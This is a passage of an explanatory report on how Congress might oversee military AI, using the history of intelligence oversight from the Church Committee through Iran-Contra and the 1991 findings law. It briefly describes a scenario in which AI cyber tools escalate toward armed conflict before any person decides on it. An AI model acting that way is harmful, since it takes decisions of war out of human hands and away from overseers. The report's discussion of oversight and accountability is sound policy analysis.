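# Legislative oversight of military AI: what the history of intelligence oversight offers

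## What is military AI, and what tools does Congress have to oversee it?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, such as drones that find their own targets, software that sorts surveillance footage and recommends strikes, and programs that attack or defend computer networks. In the United States, most of it belongs to the Defense Department, which has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. Congress funds the department and writes the laws that bind it. It also has to find out how the department spends the money and whether it follows the laws, which political scientists call oversight. Secrecy makes this harder. Congress learned most of what it knows about overseeing secret work from supervising the intelligence agencies, which it began to do seriously only after the scandals of the mid-1970s. Several proposals for governing military AI borrow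 from the rules it wrote then.

The Pentagon is reorganizing around military AI. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for making the plan more definite, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Four kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes two related categories. A supervised autonomous weapon lets an operator watch the engagement and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen, as some guided missiles do after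 launch.

The usual recent example of a fully autonomous weapon is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, or drone that circles until it finds something to hit. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) dates its deployment to February 2025. The V2U can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no radio link. But Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, though Russia has come closest. Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon with far older technology.

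The category is also hard to define because, as Just Security points out, a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can run a whole mission by itself, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A legislator who asked only what hardware the Pentagon owns would not learn whether the military lets it act alone. US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, and as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country had developed any.

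A decision-support system analyzes data and recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made it a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that is not itself a weapon system. Bondar and Mande want the definition to include this software because, they argue, the lethal decision is moving there from the munition. A House draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, instead calls for guidelines on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.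 Including "materially influence" is sensible because people tend to defer to automated recommendations, so an approval click may carry less judgment than it seems to.

AI cyber tools find weaknesses in software, exploit them, or respond to an incoming attack faster than a person could. Little is publicly known about actual tools, and the standard illustration is a scenario in which an American program and a foreign one clash and keep responding to each other, escalating toward armed conflict before anyone has decided on it. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber capabilities too.

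The newest kind of military AI is the general language model, the technology behind chatbots, in versions that run on classified networks. Models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can analyze large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, including in the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The same model can also summarize a supply contract, and nobody buys it as a weapon, so rules based on the type of product have trouble covering all its uses.

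### The devices

A notification requirement is a legal duty to tell specified committees about a particular act, either beforehand or within a set time afterward. For instance, the defense secretary must tell Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. A reporting mandate requires reports on a regular schedule. Each year through 2029, the secretary must report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Both tools give committees information but no power to stop an activity.

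A finding requires more of the executive, because the president must sign a written determination that a covert action (activity to influence conditions abroad in which the US role is meant to stay hidden) is necessary and important to national security. Findings date from the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974. The requirement had force because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* explains, the amendment barred the use of appropriated funds for covert action without a finding.

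A select committee is a panel that the House or Senate sets up for a particular job. After the Church Committee's investigation of the intelligence agencies, the Senate created one to oversee intelligence in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Subcommittees of the armed services committees had nominally handled oversight before, but many in Congress thought those subcommittees were too close to the agencies.

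Congress also controls funding, which Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, call its strongest lever over intelligence. One set of committees authorizes programs, and another, the appropriations committees, funds them. Grossman and Simon saw a weakness in this split. The intelligence committees had classified information but could not grant or withhold funds, while the appropriators who wrote the budgets mostly lacked that information, and agencies preferred dealing with the appropriators.

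### Title 10, Title 50 and who hears what

The part of the US Code that governs a secret program largely determines which committees learn of it. Title 10 mainly covers the armed forces, and Title 50 holds most of the law on intelligence. The military makes most of its required disclosures to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, together called the defense committees. Intelligence agencies have a broad duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed."

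| Activity | Main legal home | Who in Congress hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work in general | Title 50 | The two intelligence committees |
| Covert action | Title 50 | The two intelligence committees; in exceptional cases only the Gang of Eight (the four party leaders of the two chambers and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee) |
| Sensitive military cyber operations | Title 10 | The defense committees |
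| Policy on autonomous weapons, and their deployment | The yearly NDAA | The defense committees |

The line between military and intelligence activities is not always clear. An exception for "traditional military activities" keeps many secret military operations outside the covert action statute, even when they look much like covert action from abroad. The National Security Agency is an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* describes a June 2026 order that gave the agency a leading part in assessing AI models with advanced cyber abilities. The same software that picks people out of drone footage could serve both a CIA analyst and a military targeting cell, and different committees would be entitled to ask about each use.

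Oversight also depends on which committee has jurisdiction. The armed services committees opposed the creation of the intelligence committees and afterwards kept "a choke hold on matters of tactical military intelligence" (Johnson 2003, *Governing in the Absence of Angels*). As a result, the committees that Congress designed to oversee secret work have had a weak claim on battlefield intelligence, which includes much targeting software.

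### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, named the combined problem of government secrecy and opaque AI the "double black box." *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded her 2025 book of the same title, describes classification as the outer box, which hides national security decisions from the press, the public and most of Congress. The inner box is the AI model, because its users, and generally even its programmers, cannot see why it reached a given recommendation. An official with every clearance may therefore still be unable to explain a decision based on it.

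In *Losing public law values*, published by the Miller Center, Deeks describes how AI can make military decisions harder to examine and errors harder to attribute. A government lawyer can ask a human planner what factors went into a choice, but may not learn what an algorithm weighed or what data a contractor trained it on. Officials have misunderstood even tools that didn't use AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools operated and misdescribed them to the surveillance court. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the CIA or the military carried out a drone strike, and AI adds developers, trainers and vendors to the list of people who might have caused an error. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability."

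*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a book review, notes that legislators might never learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether an autonomous system contributed to civilian harm. Without those facts, Congress may not know which incidents to investigate.

The metaphor fits some systems better than others. A Harpy that homes in on radar signals has little hidden reasoning, while a language model that ranks targets has a great deal. Congress can open the outer box by ordering disclosure to members and cleared staff. For the inner box, nobody has an explanation to disclose, so Congress has to settle for substitutes such as error rates, test results and records of training data.

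### Why intelligence, and what else is on offer

People look to intelligence law because of the outer box, government secrecy. In that field, Congress has already had to decide who may know about a secret action, how soon they must be told, and who must sign off on it. Deeks added a political reason in a lecture that Handrinos (2026) summarizes in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*: legislators agree more easily on procedure than on substance, and covert action law is mostly procedure. She therefore suggests that the president sign off on high-risk uses of national security AI. She does not expect treaties to regulate these uses soon. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, she writes that much of the work on norms will happen domestically in the near term.

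Weapons testing and acquisition rules offer a different model of oversight, which is better in one respect because it examines the AI system itself (the inner box). Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked what would offset the risks if a revised directive sped up fielding or shortened testing. But under the directive the Pentagon reviews itself, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Testing also shows only whether a system performs as intended, not whether a particular use of it was lawful or wise, which is closer to what intelligence overseers try to judge.

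Proposals to ban certain military uses of AI outright draw on nuclear control. The Senate's draft of this year's NDAA would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and Deeks's proposals include a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. Bondar and Mande cite the nuclear arsenal to argue that private companies should not own software this important. The comparison seems sound for a few uses that Congress wants to rule out. It helps less with the rest, because warheads are countable objects held by the government, while most military AI is software that is easily copied and often built by private vendors.

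### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legal right to information does little unless someone in Congress goes looking or hears a complaint. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the standard account of how that happens, describes two kinds of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to catch and discourage violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and legislators respond to the complaints.

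McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress relied mainly on alarms. It has reason to do so because routine inspection takes time and wins few votes, whereas a scandal brings headlines, as Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes. Johnson, however, cites data from the political scientist Joel Aberbach in which patrols had become the more common form in later Congresses, after public distrust of government made vigilance politically rewarding. But Aberbach studied domestic policy, where outsiders can see most of what goes on.

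Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told Grossman and Simon that intelligence is "a black box" that journalists, interest groups and academics do not watch as they watch the rest of government. He contrasted this with the scandal over conditions at Walter Reed, a military hospital, which reporters exposed. Outside warnings about secret programs usually come from leaks, as when the *New York Times* revealed the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails in 2005. Congress cannot count on leakers to come forward, because they face investigation.

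Secrecy also hampers routine oversight of intelligence agencies. In a 1992 article quoted in FAS's *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013), Mary Sturtevant, then on the committee's staff, wrote that overseers were "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee." She counted about a dozen full-time budget staff across both chambers, overseeing agencies with tens of thousands of personnel. Former senator Mike DeWine said of the agencies, "They answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions." Zegart cautions in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that executive secrecy is only part of the reason oversight is weak, since Congress has also struggled to build up its own capacity.

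Notification duties partly get around these problems by requiring an agency to alert Congress to its own activities. They work only if officials recognize that an event must be reported and choose to report it.

Military AI is somewhat less secret than intelligence work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons became public in February 2026, and the intelligence committees of the 1970s seldom had a vendor's objections to alert them. Reporters and residents can also document where a missile landed, but they can't tell from the wreckage whether software proposed the target. If Patel is right, the committees may not know either.

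## How did Congress come to oversee intelligence after 1975?

Before 1974, a handful of senior legislators oversaw the CIA, mostly in private conversation. Congress created the agency in 1947 without choosing a committee to supervise it, so the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber took the job by default. Each formed an informal subcommittee of its chair, its senior minority member and a few colleagues they trusted, with one or two staff. *The Agency and the Hill* (Snider, 2008), a history that the CIA published, reports that the Senate armed services subcommittee met once in 1951 and not at all in 1971. Usually nobody transcribed the meetings, and often the only record was a memo by someone from the agency.

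The CIA was often more eager for these meetings than its overseers were. Its first legislative counsel, Walter Pforzheimer, recalled, "We couldn't get them to sit still and listen." In 1973 the agency's director, James Schlesinger, tried to brief Senator John Stennis fully on operations abroad. According to Johnson, Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!" Those who did listen rarely objected. In early 1961 the agency briefed two House subcommittees on its plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Senator William Fulbright is the only legislator who knew of the invasion in advance and is on record as opposing it.

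George Cary, a later legislative counsel, thought the subcommittee chairs had no time left for intelligence after overseeing the Defense Department. Snider concludes that committees with other large duties will never give the CIA more than a cursory look. This is a problem for overseeing military AI, because the same busy defense committees receive most of the Pentagon's AI reports.

Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint committee on intelligence as early as 1953. By January 1956, a third of the Senate had signed on to a version that gave the committee its own professional staff. The proposal failed after the chairs of the existing committees, the CIA and President Eisenhower all opposed it.

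### Chile and the "Family Jewels"

The old arrangement depended on a few long-serving committee chairs, and by 1971 several of them had died. The Vietnam War and then Watergate made younger members less willing to trust the CIA. In May 1973 CIA director James Schlesinger learned that the agency had developed photographs for the White House team that broke into the office of the psychiatrist of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Furious, he ordered CIA employees to report anything else the agency had done that might violate its charter. The replies ran to 693 pages, which a staff member nicknamed the "Family Jewels."

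William Colby, the next director, privately described the collection to four senior overseers. Only Representative Lucien Nedzi asked to read it, and he took no further action. Congress had therefore received roughly the information that a notification requirement should produce, but did not act on it.

The first new law came out of a different affair, over the CIA's actions in Chile. After a military coup overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, Colby told Nedzi's subcommittee in closed session about CIA propaganda against Allende's election in 1970. Representative Michael Harrington used a House rule to read the transcript, then leaked the substance. The uproar led to the Hughes-Ryan Amendment to the foreign aid law. Besides introducing findings, the amendment required the president to have each covert action reported to six committees, which were the armed services, appropriations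 and foreign affairs committees in each chamber. Congress has since rewritten the rules on findings. Stennis tried to remove the amendment in committee but failed, and President Ford signed it on December 30, 1974.

On December 22, 1974, the *New York Times* published Seymour Hersh's report that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists inside the United States. The subcommittees that had overseen the CIA had kept so few records that they could not defend their supervision, and neither chamber trusted them with the investigation.

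### The Church Committee as a method

On January 27, 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a select committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Senate directed it to find out how far any federal agency had engaged in "illegal, improper, or unethical activities" in intelligence. The committee had six Democrats and five Republicans, none of whom had led the old CIA subcommittees.

Church and his Republican vice chairman, John Tower, began by getting a pledge of cooperation from Ford. Staff then asked for internal reviews such as the Family Jewels and used them to decide what else to request. Documents often came late, but Congress had never seen most of this material before. The investigation had a one-year deadline but took 16 months. At its peak the committee had 150 staff, and it interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate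 Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Most hearings were closed, but in the autumn of 1975 the committee held televised hearings on a few chosen cases, including the FBI's campaign to disrupt the civil rights and antiwar movements. Its final report, in April 1976, made 96 recommendations.

*Evolution of Surveillance Policies* (Robarge, 2024), an article in the CIA's own journal, shows how large the domestic programs were. In New York, the CIA opened more than 215,000 letters to and from the Soviet Union over 21 years. It also compiled an index of 300,000 names while searching for foreign influence on the antiwar movement, but never showed that Moscow or Beijing was running the protests. The National Security Agency collected as many as 150,000 telegraph messages a month without a warrant. The committee also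 investigated plots to assassinate foreign leaders and published its conclusions on them in November 1975 despite White House pressure.

Church had publicly compared the CIA to a "rogue elephant," but his committee rejected the phrase in its final report. The committee traced the agencies' excesses to administrations of both parties since Franklin Roosevelt's, and to a failure to apply checks and balances. Its main remedy was a permanent Senate committee on intelligence.

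Accounts differ on how united the members were. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) credits Church with bipartisan support for all 14 committee reports, but *Church Committee Created*, an older Senate history page, says Tower and Barry Goldwater did not support the final one. Both can be true, since the committee had three other Republicans who could have supported it.

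### The Pike Committee and the fight over secrets

In June 1975 the *New York Times* revealed that Nedzi, the first chairman of the House inquiry, had known about the Family Jewels and done nothing. His fellow Democrats revolted, and in July the House started again with a 13-member committee under Otis Pike of New York, who had about six months to finish.

Unlike Church, Pike asked what intelligence cost, whether it worked and who controlled it. His committee concluded that the foreign intelligence budget was three or four times what Congress had been told, and that the agencies had misjudged events such as the 1973 Middle East war. It also found the CIA "utterly responsive" to the president and his national security adviser, though Pike had privately suspected the agency of being out of control. This finding was arguably more useful than the discovery of any single abuse, because it meant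 that Congress had to supervise the White House as well as the CIA.

Few people read the Pike committee's report at the time, because of a quarrel over who could release secrets. Pike refused to have his staff sign CIA-style secrecy agreements and held that his committee could declassify documents by itself. In September 1975 the committee released part of a CIA summary from the 1973 war, including four words about Egyptian communications security that the agency wanted withheld. Ford cut off the committee's access to classified material. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger urged him to stand firm, although Kissinger had already leaked the same information to two journalists for a biography.

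Pike seems to have had the stronger legal case. *The CIA's Constitutional Crisis* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2017) reproduces a brief in which the CIA's own lawyers saw no "realistic way" for the agency to win in court. But Pike's deadline was close, and he accepted a compromise. The committee got its documents, including some 90,000 pages from the CIA, and the president got the final say over whether disputed material could be released. In January 1976 Ford argued that the deal covered the committee's own report, and Pike disagreed. The House sided with Ford, 246 to 124, and Pike complained that it had voted to withhold a document it had not read. The *Village Voice* printed a leaked copy two weeks later.

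Haines (1999), in *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA*, puts much of the blame on Pike's confrontational manner and his young, inexperienced staff. Church had mixed younger staff with Capitol Hill professionals and former intelligence officers, and the CIA bargained with them over disclosures. Haines was the CIA's historian, so his sympathy for the agency is predictable, but some of the conduct he describes is hard to excuse. Pike's staff once asked for "any and all documents" on a series of covert operations, that day if possible. They gave the agency one day to comment on a 338-page draft. Pike's threats did get him the papers, but he made a serious mistake by agreeing to a rule on publication without settling whether it applied to his own report.

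### Two committees and a three-page law

The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee through Senate Resolution 400, which passed 72 to 22 in May 1976. Several provisions addressed failures of the old system. The chair could not also lead a major standing committee. Members were limited to eight years so that they would not grow too close to the agencies. The majority party would hold only one more seat than the minority, whatever the balance in the Senate. Within two years the committee had about 50 staff.

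The House did not create a permanent intelligence committee until July 1977, partly because members did not want to repeat the experience of the Pike Committee. House Resolution 658, which established the new committee, passed by only 227 to 171. Republicans objected that Democrats would take nine of the 13 seats, and some liberals feared a return to oversight by a secretive few. The House and Senate committees have a mixed record, but they gave Congress a permanent staff that worked only on intelligence.

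The committees still lacked a firm legal right to information. Under Resolution 400, the Senate only expected agencies to keep its committee "fully and currently informed." President Carter ordered them to do so for both the House and Senate committees in 1978, and the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 put the duty into statute. The duty covered significant failures, illegal activities and significant operations that agencies were still planning. Agencies also had to hand over documents on request, and could not refuse just because the documents revealed sources and methods.

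In return, the executive branch could report covert action to fewer committees. By then Hughes-Ryan required reports to eight, the original six plus the two new intelligence committees. The 1980 Act cut this to the two intelligence committees, and let the president tell only the Gang of Eight in extraordinary circumstances. It gave neither committee a veto and set no criminal penalties. Reformers had wanted far more and had drafted a 276-page charter for the intelligence agencies. Johnson notes that the Act that passed was three pages long, with a preamble that seemed to let presidents put their constitutional duties first.

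### Did scandal drive the reforms?

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked on the Church Committee's staff, has developed this history into a general account of oversight. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick 2018) summarizes his account as a cycle in which a shock with sustained press coverage leads Congress to investigate intensely. Congress then monitors the agencies closely for a time, and sometimes passes new laws, before its attention drifts until the next scandal.

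The years from 1974 to 1980 fit fairly well with the idea that a shock prompts reform and attention then fades. Hersh's article came out in December 1974, and both chambers had investigating committees by the end of February 1975. The shrinking of the charter also seems to reflect fading attention. But the domestic spying scandal cannot explain Hughes-Ryan, which had passed both chambers by mid-December, before Hersh's article appeared. The leak about Chile can explain it, if a leak by a legislator counts as a shock.

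Earlier shocks are a bigger problem for the theory. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and the Bay of Pigs invasion failed in 1961, but neither event changed the system. In 1970 a former officer exposed an Army program in which more than 1,500 operatives monitored protesters and other domestic groups. The Senate held hearings, but they did not lead to a new oversight body. By 1975 the old chairs had lost much of their power and Watergate had reduced trust in the executive. A scandal probably leads to new oversight only when the people who could suppress it are weak. Even then, heavy press coverage does not guarantee major reform. Slick points out that Edward Snowden's leaks about electronic surveillance filled front pages for months but led to only modest changes in the law.

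Critics said the inquiries endangered the country, especially after Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, was murdered in December 1975. The committees had not leaked his name, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *Post Watergate Intelligence Investigations*. The CIA's smaller budget and the new restrictions on its operations, which Robarge describes, are a better argument that the inquiries did harm. But some of what the CIA lost was worth little. Internal reviews in the 1960s had already judged that the mail program produced too little intelligence to justify the effort and risk.

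Robarge also thinks the reputation of the Family Jewels is exaggerated. About 30 percent of the collection consists of duplicates, blank pages, press clippings and the like, and much of the rest describes innocent activities. He stresses that presidents had approved the programs that caused the outcry. These are fair corrections to the legend of a rogue agency, but the agency still opened the letters, and presidential approval is a reason to put the president's name on the record, as Hughes-Ryan did.

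### What would an inquiry into military AI need?

Church's investigators knew what to ask for because the agencies had already compiled lists of their own misdeeds. An inquiry into military AI would need a similar record, perhaps an inventory of systems in use with their test results, waivers and known failures. A defense secretary could order one, as Schlesinger did when he was CIA director.

Investigators would also want records of individual decisions: what data the software had, what it recommended, which version was running, who approved the action and how long they took to decide. The paper files of the 1960s existed because officials write memos. Nobody can subpoena a log that was never kept, so Congress would have to require these logs well before it had a scandal to investigate.

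The committee would also need engineers alongside its lawyers and former officers. Church's staff of 150 struggled to organize 110,000 documents, and the logs of a single targeting system could easily outnumber those. The engineers would have to rerun a model on old inputs to check whether it gave the same answer, which requires a working copy of the model on a secure network. A private company would often hold that copy, so a presidential pledge like the one Ford gave Church would not be enough. The committee would need the power to subpoena vendors, and contracts that required them to comply.

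A select committee on military AI would also have to settle who controls the publication of secrets. After the Pike affair, both chambers wrote procedures for releasing secrets over a president's objection. In the House version, the intelligence committee votes to disclose, the president has five days to object personally in writing, and the full House can then decide. Those procedures belong to the intelligence committees, so the new committee would need its own, preferably in its founding resolution so that they are in place before it receives classified documents.

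## What is a presidential finding, and did it control covert action?

The presidential findings that Hughes-Ryan introduced in 1974 did not have to be in writing. The current law, section 3093 of Title 50, is far more detailed. Congress wrote most of it in 1991, after the Reagan administration had found several ways around the earlier rules.

### What section 3093 requires

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* does not define covert action by method, so secretly paying a foreign newspaper and secretly arming rebels would both qualify. Spying does not qualify, because its main purpose is to acquire intelligence. The statute also excludes traditional counterintelligence, diplomatic, law enforcement and military activities, and routine support for most of them.

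The action must be necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" as well as important to national security, and the president alone makes that judgment. The finding must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. It must also state whether the government expects to use outsiders it does not control, such as another country or a private financier. A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or of a US statute. This restriction does not mention international law, though the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* suggests that committees ask about it anyway.

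If there is no time to write a finding, someone must record the president's decision when it is made and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot authorize past actions. Hughes-Ryan banned spending appropriated funds without a finding, and the ban now covers money from any source.

The president must report the finding in writing to the two intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances, he can tell only the Gang of Eight. If he gives no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

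The president must also report significant changes to a covert action and significant new undertakings within it. Since 2010 the statute has listed factors he should consider in deciding whether an undertaking is significant, including the risk of deaths, a need for wider legal authority, the cost, and the damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked. Even with a finding, no covert action may aim to influence politics, public opinion, policies or media in the United States.

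The president must tell Congress about a covert action but does not need its approval, and a neighboring section of the U.S. Code rules out reading the law to require the committees' consent. Members can object in private, and Congress can refuse to fund the operation. The Congressional Research Service quotes Snider, the historian of the CIA's dealings with Congress, who explains that this matters because an administration will want Congress to have supported any operation that might end in disaster, and will need new money for any operation that lasts more than a year.

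### Nicaragua and the limits of a briefing

Nicaragua was the first serious test of the notification rules Congress wrote in 1980. On December 1, 1981, Reagan signed a finding that provided $19 million to train and support 500 men against the leftist Sandinista government. These men were the start of the rebel army known as the contras. *From consensus to fracture*, a study of Congress's response to the program, shows that the CIA's briefings to Congress did not match the plan. Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, had written to him that the force's "ultimate goal" was to "liberate Nicaragua." But CIA director William Casey told the intelligence committees that the program was small and meant to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador. The force grew to 1,100 men by February 1982 and about 7,000 in 1983, according to the study.

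Congress learned much of this from journalists and from its own members' travels. After *Newsweek* described the operation in November 1982, Representative Tom Harkin proposed banning all funds for military activities in or against Nicaragua. Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, offered a milder amendment that barred the CIA and the Defense Department from supporting armed groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua." The House passed it 411 to 0. The administration denied having that purpose, whatever the contras wanted, so it could accept this first Boland Amendment.

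The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had more success by asking for a better finding. In May 1983, according to its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1985), the committee refused to approve more money until the administration set out its objectives in a new finding. Casey brought an outline in August. Members thought it too broad, but the version that he and Secretary of State George Shultz presented on September 20 met most of their objections. The committee had no right to reject a finding, but its influence over funding gave it something close to a veto. Congress then capped spending on the program at $24 million for the year.

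The improvement in relations lasted until January 1984, when the CIA began mining Nicaragua's harbors. The CIA said it briefed the House committee on January 31 but did not brief the Senate committee until March 8. The New York Times (1984) reported that the Senate committee's staff director had asked for a briefing in late January and that the CIA had twice asked for a delay. The committee's vice chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, complained that even on March 8 the mining came up in only one "singularly obscure" sentence during a two-hour meeting.

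Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican chairman, had been defending the program on the Senate floor without knowing about the mines. He wrote to Casey that "this is no way to run a railroad." The Senate voted 84 to 12 for a resolution against funding the mining. The House followed with a vote of 281 to 111, as NZPA-Reuter's *House urges end to mining* reported. Neither vote bound the president. Casey first told CIA employees that the agency had met every legal requirement, but on April 26 he apologized to the Senate committee.

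The CIA had some room to argue that it had complied. The 1980 Act required advance notice of any "significant anticipated intelligence activity," and each new covert action counted as one. It was less clear whether a dramatic step inside an existing program needed a separate notice. On June 6, 1984, Casey signed what are now known as the Casey accords with the Senate committee. The CIA agreed to give prior notice of any step that was politically sensitive, could have serious consequences, involved US personnel, changed the program's scope or needed the president's approval. It also agreed to brief the committee every year on all ongoing covert actions.

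In 1986 Casey and the committee's leaders also agreed that the committee would be notified before significant military equipment was first delivered in an ongoing operation. They reportedly did so several months after Reagan had secretly authorized missile sales to Iran (Congressional Research Service, 2006), which Casey knew about but the committee did not.

### Iran-Contra

The uproar over the mining led Congress to cut off all funds for the contras' military operations. Reagan signed this stricter Boland Amendment on October 12, 1984. He also told his staff to keep the contras together "body and soul," according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987). The job went to the staff of the National Security Council, a White House advisory body, and mainly to Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff. Between June 1984 and early 1986, Reagan and his aides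 secretly raised $34 million for the contras from other countries. North delivered the aid through a private network that had its own planes, ship and Swiss bank accounts. Reagan signed no finding for this operation, and nobody notified Congress.

In September 1985, after press reports about North, the House intelligence committee's new chairman, Lee Hamilton, questioned Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser. McFarlane denied everything. Hamilton replied, "I for one am willing to take you at your word," and the committee dropped the matter. The journalists Joel Brinkley and Stephen Engelberg tell this story in their introduction to the abridged report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1988). The later investigation needed almost 100 staff, subpoenas and nearly 11 months to answer the questions Hamilton had asked.

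The arms sales to Iran began in the summer of 1985 as an attempt to free American hostages in Lebanon. With Reagan's approval, Israel shipped 504 antitank missiles in August and September, then 18 antiaircraft missiles in November. Reagan had not signed a finding for any of these shipments. The encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair* records that the early shipments supposedly rested on "oral" findings, which the oversight laws did not authorize.

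On December 5, 1985, Reagan signed a finding meant to authorize the November shipment after the fact. It described a plain trade of arms for hostages. John Poindexter, who had just succeeded McFarlane, destroyed it a year later because, he testified, it would have embarrassed the president politically.

Reagan signed another finding on January 6, 1986, for further shipments through Israel. The CIA's general counsel warned that such sales might violate the Arms Export Control Act, so on January 17 Reagan signed a new finding that had the United States sell the missiles directly. Poindexter recommended not telling Congress, and Reagan agreed. In February the United States sold Iran 1,000 antitank missiles, and North sent part of the profit to the contras. By then the Iran sales shared bank accounts with North's covert support for the contras, which no signed finding covered.

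North and Poindexter said they feared leaks. The Iran-Contra committees did not accept this, partly because North himself said that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about the contra operation. The committees concluded that the staff had hidden it so that Congress would not learn they were evading the Boland Amendment.

### How late is "timely"?

The Iran sales became public in November 1986, about ten months after the January findings. The 1980 Act let a president withhold advance notice if he informed the committees "in a timely fashion." On December 17, Assistant Attorney General Charles Cooper defended the delay in the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement* (1986).

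Cooper argued that the Constitution gives the president broad authority over foreign affairs, and that secret diplomacy and intelligence operations are central to it. Courts try to read statutes in ways that avoid constitutional conflict, so a law that affects this authority should leave the president as much discretion as its words allow. "Timely" is a vague word, and a fixed deadline could endanger any operation that took longer. Cooper concluded that the president could wait until he judged that telling the committees would no longer threaten the operation's success.

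The opinion is weaker on what Congress intended. Senator Walter Huddleston, who sponsored the 1980 provision, wanted notice "as soon as possible," but Cooper treated this as a personal view. Stansfield Turner, then the CIA director, testified that Congress should generally hear of lengthy operations at their start. Cooper replied that "generally" did not mean always. He admitted in a footnote that he had written under urgent time pressure and had not tried to set out both sides. He also described the sales as "limited quantities of defensive arms," but the Iran-Contra committees listed shipments totaling 2,004 antitank missiles.

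More seriously, Cooper's reading makes the duty to report weakest for the longest operations. A covert action that went on for years and always seemed close to success might never have to be reported.

### The 1990 veto and the 1991 Act

Congress and the White House argued for several years over how to close this gap. In October 1989, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, reached an understanding with the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee. The understanding still allowed the president to delay notice, or to give none if he asserted his constitutional powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy*.

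In November 1990, Bush vetoed the bill that would have rewritten the law on findings. The bill defined covert action to include asking a foreign government or private citizen to carry one out for the United States. Congress wanted to prevent a repeat of the contra fundraising. Bush objected that diplomats would not know when a sensitive conversation with an ally had turned into a request that needed a finding. His objection had some merit, since allies routinely discuss each other's secret operations. Congress dropped the clause and instead required findings to disclose any planned use of third parties. Bush signed the revised bill in August 1991.

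Most of the statute's main rules match something that went wrong in the 1980s.

| What happened | Rule today |
|---|---|
| Officials relied on "oral" findings for early arms shipments to Iran | A finding must be in writing, within 48 hours in an emergency |
| Reagan signed a finding for a shipment that had already taken place | A finding cannot approve past actions |
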